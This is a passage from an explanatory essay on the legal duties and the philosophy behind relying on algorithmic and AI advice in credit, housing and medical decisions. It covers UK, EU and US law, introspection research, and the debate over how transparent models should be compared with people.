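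Answering the second question requires separate figures for each group. Suppose the tool is wrong about 10% of 1,000 applicants. That could mean 45 errors among the 900 applicants without a serious mental illness (5%) and 55 among the 100 who have one (55%). An official who knew only the overall figure would have no reason to check the predictions for applicants with a serious mental illness more carefully, even though the tool is wrong about most of them.

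A council may have no such figures because nobody has collected them. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the *Tameside* duty as one way to challenge decisions weakened by this kind of missing information.

Paul Craig, the author of a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests that courts should review such decisions more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Under *Wednesbury*, a council in the homelessness example that had read the supplier's brochure, with its single accuracy figure, could say that it had made some inquiry, and a court that defers to the council on how far to inquire might accept this.

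Huq replies that the existing standard can already require more. What an authority must know to decide rationally depends on the circumstances, so if it relies heavily on a tool, it may need evidence that the tool is reliable. A recent immigration case gives this argument some support, since it shows that courts can evidently require more inquiry without a special rule for AI. The High Court held in 2025 that the Home Secretary has a more onerous duty of inquiry when deciding whether to detain people who appear to have severe mental health conditions (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026, *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*). But that case concerned people's liberty and doesn't show that a court would be equally strict about a housing tool, so Craig's worry remains reasonable until a court rules on one.

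Either version of the duty helps only people who know that a tool was involved. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often don't know that AI is being used in ways that affect them. It also called the legal landscape "patchy and confused".

### When a person takes part in the decision

*Tameside* applies to public bodies whether or not they use computers. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR set separate rules for automated decisions, and these apply to banks too. The safeguards in them have applied since 5 February 2026.

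Article 22A defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Article 22B restricts significant, solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C covers all significant, solely automated decisions that use personal data. It requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

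These safeguards don't apply once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, sets out what that involvement requires. For every decision, the person should review the case before the decision takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. The person should also have the training to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". Occasional spot checks are not enough. The regulator gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

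If the bank were British and automatically refused everyone with a score of 25% or more, the applicant with the 40% score would have all the Article 22C rights. The applicant would have none of them if an officer properly reviewed each refusal, but would keep them if the officer merely clicked "confirm". An outsider may find it hard to tell which the officer did. The experiments showed that people with full authority to reject wrong advice often accept it. The bank could use the results of its planted-error tests to support a claim that its officers were meaningfully involved.

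The guidance is harder to apply to a complex model because nobody can fully follow its logic. An officer who knows the model's record and has tested some changed inputs understands its outputs and limitations. The officer arguably understands enough of its logic too, but the draft is unclear on that point. The final version had not been published by mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

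When a public authority makes a decision, Article 22C applies if the official's part is a formality, while the *Tameside* duty requires an official who plays a real part to have a sufficient basis for relying on the tool. Neither rule applies to a private bank whose officers play a real part.

### Machine output in American courts

American federal courts have a more explicit test, but it was written for human experts. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls an expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that four conditions hold:

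- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony has a basis in sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court listed things a judge may consider when assessing a method, including whether anyone has tested it, its known or potential error rate, and whether other specialists accept it. The judge therefore does some of the checking that Goldman's juror can't.

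Suppose the applicant sues the bank, and the bank relies on the 40% score to prove that the applicant was a bad risk. The bank's expert witness would have to explain why only 22% of earlier borrowers with similar scores defaulted, which bears on the third condition. If a clerk had recorded the missed payment by mistake, the expert's opinion would fail the second condition, no matter how good the model was.

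But Rule 702 applies to witnesses. A party might instead submit the model's output through an employee who knows nothing about the method, or with a certificate that the print-out is authentic. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. The draft rule covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would be subject to Rule 702 if it came from a witness. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. The draft exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

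The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant because the existing rules on experts can already deal with sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) thought it unlikely that anyone would risk offering such technical evidence without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence" is too vague because, taken literally, it would include a computer print-out. Becker argued in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that the rule would blur the line between evidence and expert testimony and invite needless technical disputes.

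The charge of vagueness is serious, but better drafting could fix it. The claim of redundancy is weaker, because Rule 702, as worded, doesn't cover output presented without an expert. Whether that gap matters depends on how often parties would use it, and the critics may be right that they rarely would.

*Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, from Proskauer, reports that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and that the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The committee's agenda book records two hearings and more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward. In its report for its parent committee's June meeting, it recommended no action for now and said it had revised the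 draft and would study it further, along with the problem of deepfakes (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

LexVisio reported plans for a small autumn conference on the draft. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Rule 707 is therefore still a proposal, and American judges have to deal with machine output under the existing rules.

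### The EU court on explaining a credit score

The leading European judgment on the duty to explain is case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked the agency how it had reached that result, it cited trade secrecy. An Austrian court then referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

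Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement. The explanation has to help the person exercise their other GDPR rights, including the right to contest the decision.

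The court then said it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, which comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. In the loan case, the bank could say that the predicted risk would have been 15% without the missed payment and 20% with low debt, and that it lends when the risk is below 25%.

This was a suggestion to the Austrian court, so it doesn't mean that any counterfactual is enough. A counterfactual about debt, for example, wouldn't show that the bank had wrongly recorded a missed payment. Article 15 separately gives people access to their own data, and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal should ask for this data as well as the explanation.

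A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. National law can't automatically deny access whenever trade secrets are involved.

The right to this explanation applies only if the decision is automated within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), the court held that producing a score can be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules just by having an officer relay an outside agency's score. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine for Uber with Article 22.

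### The AI Act and the new consumer credit rules

Two newer EU laws give rights to people whose cases a human officer decided with a model's help. The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most ordinary loans to private customers.

| Law | When it applies | What the applicant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The decision is solely automated, or a lender draws strongly on an automated score | The procedure and principles applied to their data, human intervention, and a chance to contest the decision |
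| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the assessment and the decision |

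The credit directive is probably the most useful of the three for an applicant refused by an officer. It applies when automated processing was only part of the assessment, and it lets the applicant ask for a review as well as an explanation. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026, through each member state's own legislation. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little for borrowers. It matters more in areas such as recruitment.

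None of these laws requires a particular method of explanation. A bank could try to satisfy them with a list of Shapley values, but it would also have to state the baseline used to calculate those values.

The AI Act also covers the period before the decision. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret their output correctly and override it. It explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions come closest to a European duty to inquire, and they apply to private lenders as well as public bodies. But they require the ability to oversee a system, and an officer can have that ability without using it.

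The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 14, 26 and 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal didn't change the date for Article 86. A lender should check the text in force before relying on either date for its oversight duties.

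### What a clinician must be able to review

Under a 2016 amendment to the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software's advice. It must also meet other conditions. For example, software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

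The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The guidance recommends that suppliers describe in plain language how the software works, which data they used to develop it and how they validated it. The software should also flag a patient's missing or unexpected inputs. Suppliers can provide much of this information, which concerns the model's record and inputs, even if nobody can follow the model step by step. The FDA also considers how much time the clinician has, since someone responding to an emergency may not have time to review the software's output properly.

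A supplier can still sell an opaque model that fails the test as a medical device, subject to the FDA's requirements, so the regulator does some of the checking that the clinician can't. Clinicians may not check software that passes the test either, as the insulin study with scrambled explanations suggests.

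## How questioning a model differs from questioning a human adviser

If an officer at the bank, not a model, had refused the applicant, the applicant could ask why and get an answer in ordinary words. Most people would find that more satisfying than a score. Whether it would tell them more depends on how well people know what led to their own decisions, and psychologists have disagreed about this for half a century.

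### How well people report their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

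In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which contained a hint. For example, the researchers expected "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. The eight hints raised the average share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Both the design and the result are close to those of the planted-hint test for language models.

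People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. Of those who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but the noise hadn't lowered the group's ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a decision usually judge which causes would be plausible rather than consult a memory of how they made it. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In support, Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment named much the same influences as the participants did.

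These experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. The people in the survey may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A hint may also have been only one of several causes of a student's answer. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer without a hint, about half of those who gave it after a hint didn't need the hint, and their explanations may have been correct. Later critics added that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the studies used the wrong statistical tests.

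Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations, rather than infer this from group averages. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% even counting those they mentioned later. Their explanations were as detailed and confident as the ones they gave for real choices, and some cited a feature that only the rejected face had.

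The researchers call this choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were too embarrassed to say so.

A more serious limit of the experiments is that choosing a face or a jam is a quick matter of taste with no consequences. A loan officer who had studied an application for an hour might well notice if somebody reversed the decision. The experiments show that people can give confident reasons for a choice they never made, but not that people's reasons for their real choices are usually false.

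The best recent evidence is more favourable to human advisers. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is a study in which people made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, with options that differed in nine attributes. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations for the others were still 0.75 and 0.82.

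Other participants saw all of one person's choices and earned more for working out the weights more accurately, but they were less accurate than the person who had made the choices. People therefore seem to know something about their decisions that a careful observer can't infer, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson found. Morris and colleagues also criticise research from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everybody weighs all the attributes, when only 40% of their own participants did.

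The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues listed every attribute on the screen and told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, while Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that people had no reason to suspect. A loan officer can probably say fairly accurately how much weight they give to debt and missed payments, but they are much less likely to know whether the applicant's clothes affected the decision.

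### The dispute over a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that we hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people, possibly because we overestimate how transparent people are. They quote a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-groomed young applicant than to an unshaven one. In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. According to Emma Young (2022), Bonezzi and colleagues think this is because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

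Zerilli and colleagues base their alternative on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. We can explain why Mary stays at home on Saturday night by saying that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. They argue that explanations of a model's decisions should be similar, giving the facts that counted and what would have changed the result. They support a legal right to an explanation, but object to demands to see a model's inner workings. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee said that using neural networks for some important decisions might have to wait until thorough explanations were available. Such a delay could leave the decisions to people who make them less well and are no easier to inspect.

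Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent. The second premise looks weak even if the first is true. If a doctor and a model are both too opaque, we could reasonably ask for more transparency from both, and it may be easier to get from the model.

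In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard in which we demand more transparency by default from software than from people. They argue that we can redesign software far more easily than brains, so we bear more responsibility for what software does. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The Boeing 737 Max had software that adjusted the angle of the aircraft and relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing would leave out its dependence on a single sensor, which is the fault that engineers needed to find.

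They also doubt that every model has reasons of the kind Zerilli and colleagues want. A program that recognises dogs may rely on an arithmetic combination of pixel colours that has no everyday meaning. No belief we could attribute to the program would then predict what it does with the next picture. An explanation that approximates the combination in familiar words may misrepresent it, and the user can't check whether it does.

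Much of this disagreement comes from having different questioners in mind. A crash investigator, or a supplier who can change the design, needs to know about the sensor. A loan officer deciding on one application can't change the model, so a description of its internal layers would be useless, but a faithful account of which facts affected the prediction would help. Zerilli and colleagues are right about what the officer needs, but they overestimate how easily the officer can get it from an opaque model.

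A more practical reason to ask more of models is that we can test them in ways that don't work on people. Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that human decisions are often opaque to outsiders and may be little clearer to insiders. We can't tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code either, but we can examine its data and probe its outputs.

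A loan applicant who suspects that a model penalises women can ask someone to rerun it with only the applicant's sex changed. A human loan officer can't repeat a decision this way, because they will remember the first application and probably guess the purpose of the second. Researchers can find a pattern by sending matched applications to many officers, but this doesn't show what one particular officer would have done. Rerunning the model is impossible for applicants if nobody outside the bank has access to it, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues want regulation of how people design algorithms.

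### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers think that a well-tested model needs no explanation. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long worked this way. Doctors had good grounds to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they knew that it worked. He also warned that plausible theories of how treatments work have often misled doctors, so demanding an explanation could harm patients if it made predictions less accurate. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a related case in 2021. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), they hold that trust in AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and doesn't necessarily require transparency.

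The comparison with aspirin is weaker than it first appears. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. The usual test of a model measures only how well its predictions match past outcomes, and the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have passed it. London's argument therefore supports relying on a model if a trial has shown that using it improves results, but gives much less support if only the model's accuracy has been measured.

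A model's track record also doesn't show which of its predictions are wrong. If a model is right about 90 applicants in 100, one of the ten errors may come from a missed payment that was recorded by mistake, and only somebody who checks the inputs will find it. The applicant may also have a right to reasons, however reliable the model is. Durán and Jongsma accept part of this, because they think a reliable result can justify a doctor's belief without being enough to justify acting on it.

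A good record is probably enough when the model was tested in conditions close to those it is used in, the case is ordinary, and nobody has relevant information that the model lacks. These conditions are hard to confirm without asking at least a few questions about the case.

### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

An officer who has good grounds for relying on the model may still disagree with it. Preemptionism is the view that a better judge's verdict should replace one's own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended it for human authorities. Lange sets out the main argument for it, that mixing one's own judgement with a more reliable person's risks making the result less accurate.

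Suppose the model is right about 80 applicants in 100, the officer alone is right about 70, and their errors are independent. The two will disagree about 38 applicants, and the model will be right about 24 of those. The officer will make 80 right decisions by always following the model, but only 75 by tossing a coin whenever they disagree.

Lange rejects preemptionism for AI. A system may not have considered everything the user knows, and its strong record can lead users to assume that it has. A doctor who abandons their own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has nothing left with which to judge it, and a specialist who always defers may lose the skill to notice errors. On Lange's "total evidence" view, the output of a reliable system is a weighty reason among others. Users should normally defer to it, but should withhold or reconsider deference if any of these conditions holds:

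- The question lies outside the area for which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The loan applicant's case meets the second condition because only about 22% of past borrowers with scores near 40% defaulted, and the third because two equally accurate models predicted 22% and 19%. It also meets the fourth if the applicant can show substantial savings. The officer should therefore not defer to the 40% prediction.

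Exceptions like these can work better than always deferring to the model or tossing a coin. Suppose the officer has evidence the model never used in 10 of the 38 disagreements, and is right in nine of those 10. If the officer overrides the model in those cases and follows it in the other 28, the officer gets 88 decisions right.

Lange's view is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. When none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, and the user's own reasons count mainly when the system may have missed them. A preemptionist could accept much of that. In practice, the two views differ on how readily users should look for exceptions. The experiments don't settle this, because the dermatologists ignored most of the good advice they received, while the radiologists followed much of the bad advice. Lange's conditions are still more useful than a general instruction to stay critical,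 because the officer can check each of them. Lange concedes that few current AI systems warrant this kind of deference, although some medical imaging tools come close.

### The two advisers point by point

Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts need changes before they apply to models. The table below has separate columns for a formula like the bank's and for a language model, because the two differ from a human adviser in different ways.

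| Point | Human adviser | Formula or similar model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable tests | Remembers the first question, so a second trial isn't a clean test | Gives the same output for the same input, so users can change one fact and compare | Allows a fresh session, but answers vary, so users need several runs |
| Stated reasons | Fairly accurate about factors they attended to, poor on unsuspected influences | None of its own | Fluent and partly informative, but often incomplete |
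| Shared background knowledge | Knows how jobs, debts and families work | Has only its inputs | Has broad knowledge from text, but knows about this applicant only what the user supplies |
| An ill-posed question | Can object to it | Returns a number anyway | Can object, but may answer anyway |
| Interests | Their own pay and career | Those of the supplier and the bank | Those of the developer and of any business that adapts the model |
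| Answerability for error | Can lose a job, a licence or a lawsuit | Falls entirely on people | Falls entirely on people |
| Mistakes across many users | Differ partly from one adviser to another | Identical for everyone who uses it | Similar for everyone who uses it, and correlated with other models' mistakes |

Language models have narrowed the difference between models and human advisers in stating reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a test much like that of Morris and colleagues on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They trained it to choose as 100 characters would, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had random preferences about five attributes, but the training examples showed only the choices. The model then reported how much weight it gave each attribute when choosing for a character. These reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights revealed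 by its choices. Without this training, the correlation was 0.10, so general knowledge of what people like doesn't explain the result.

Practice in correctly reporting other characters' preferences raised the correlation to 0.74. That is within the range for people, although the researchers calculated the two sets of correlations differently, so they aren't strictly comparable. Much as with people, the test covers only listed attributes, so a model that reports those accurately may still omit an influence nobody thought to list, such as the applicant's religion. Language models now often display hesitation or self-doubt, although Lange writes that AI systems don't. But their hedging and visible reasoning can't be taken as reliable signs of error.

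Language models have also come closer to human advisers in background knowledge, which matters most when the question itself is faulty. The bank's formula has no input for the size of the loan, so it gives this applicant 40% whether they want to borrow $500 or $50,000. A colleague would ask how much before giving an opinion. A language model has the knowledge to ask the same thing, but the officer can't count on it doing so. Even if it asks a sensible question, its answer may not be sound. In the experiment on everyday decisions, people checked an assistant's recommendations less carefully after it had asked about their preferences.

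Conflicts of interest are harder to discover with a model than with a human adviser. Lange suggests that AI systems may reduce such conflicts because they operate without social or economic pressures, but their suppliers still need to please customers. If banks judge a supplier by their losses from default, the supplier has a reason to overstate risk, because refusing more applicants reduces those losses and the bank's accounts don't show which refused applicants would have repaid. A client can ask a mortgage broker about commission, whereas a loan officer using a model would have to ask who chose its target and test data, and how the bank decides whether to renew the supplier's contract.

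Language models haven't changed who is responsible for mistakes. Doctors know they could lose their licence for careless advice, which gives patients some reason to expect care. An expert witness has to answer the other side's questions, but an employee who presents a model's output in court may know nothing about the method. A language model can generate an apology for an error, but the apology doesn't commit anyone to putting the error right. Before relying on a model, the officer should know whether the supplier, the bank or the officer would have to correct its mistakes.

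Shared mistakes matter most to the people being judged. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the applicants who would repay. If their officers judge independently, only about one such applicant in 3,000 will be refused by all five. If the lenders all use the same model with the same threshold, they will refuse the same one in five. The total number of wrong refusals doesn't change, but the same people receive all of them and have nowhere else to borrow.

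Human loan officers may share the same training and prejudices, so their mistakes aren't fully independent either, and the difference between them and a shared model is smaller than it seems. A shared model also has an advantage, because its supplier can correct an error for every lender at once, while a prejudice has to be corrected in one officer after another. Language models probably increase the risk of shared mistakes, since many institutions use the same few models and even models from different developers often make the same errors. An applicant refused by one lender should therefore ask the next whether it uses the same model.
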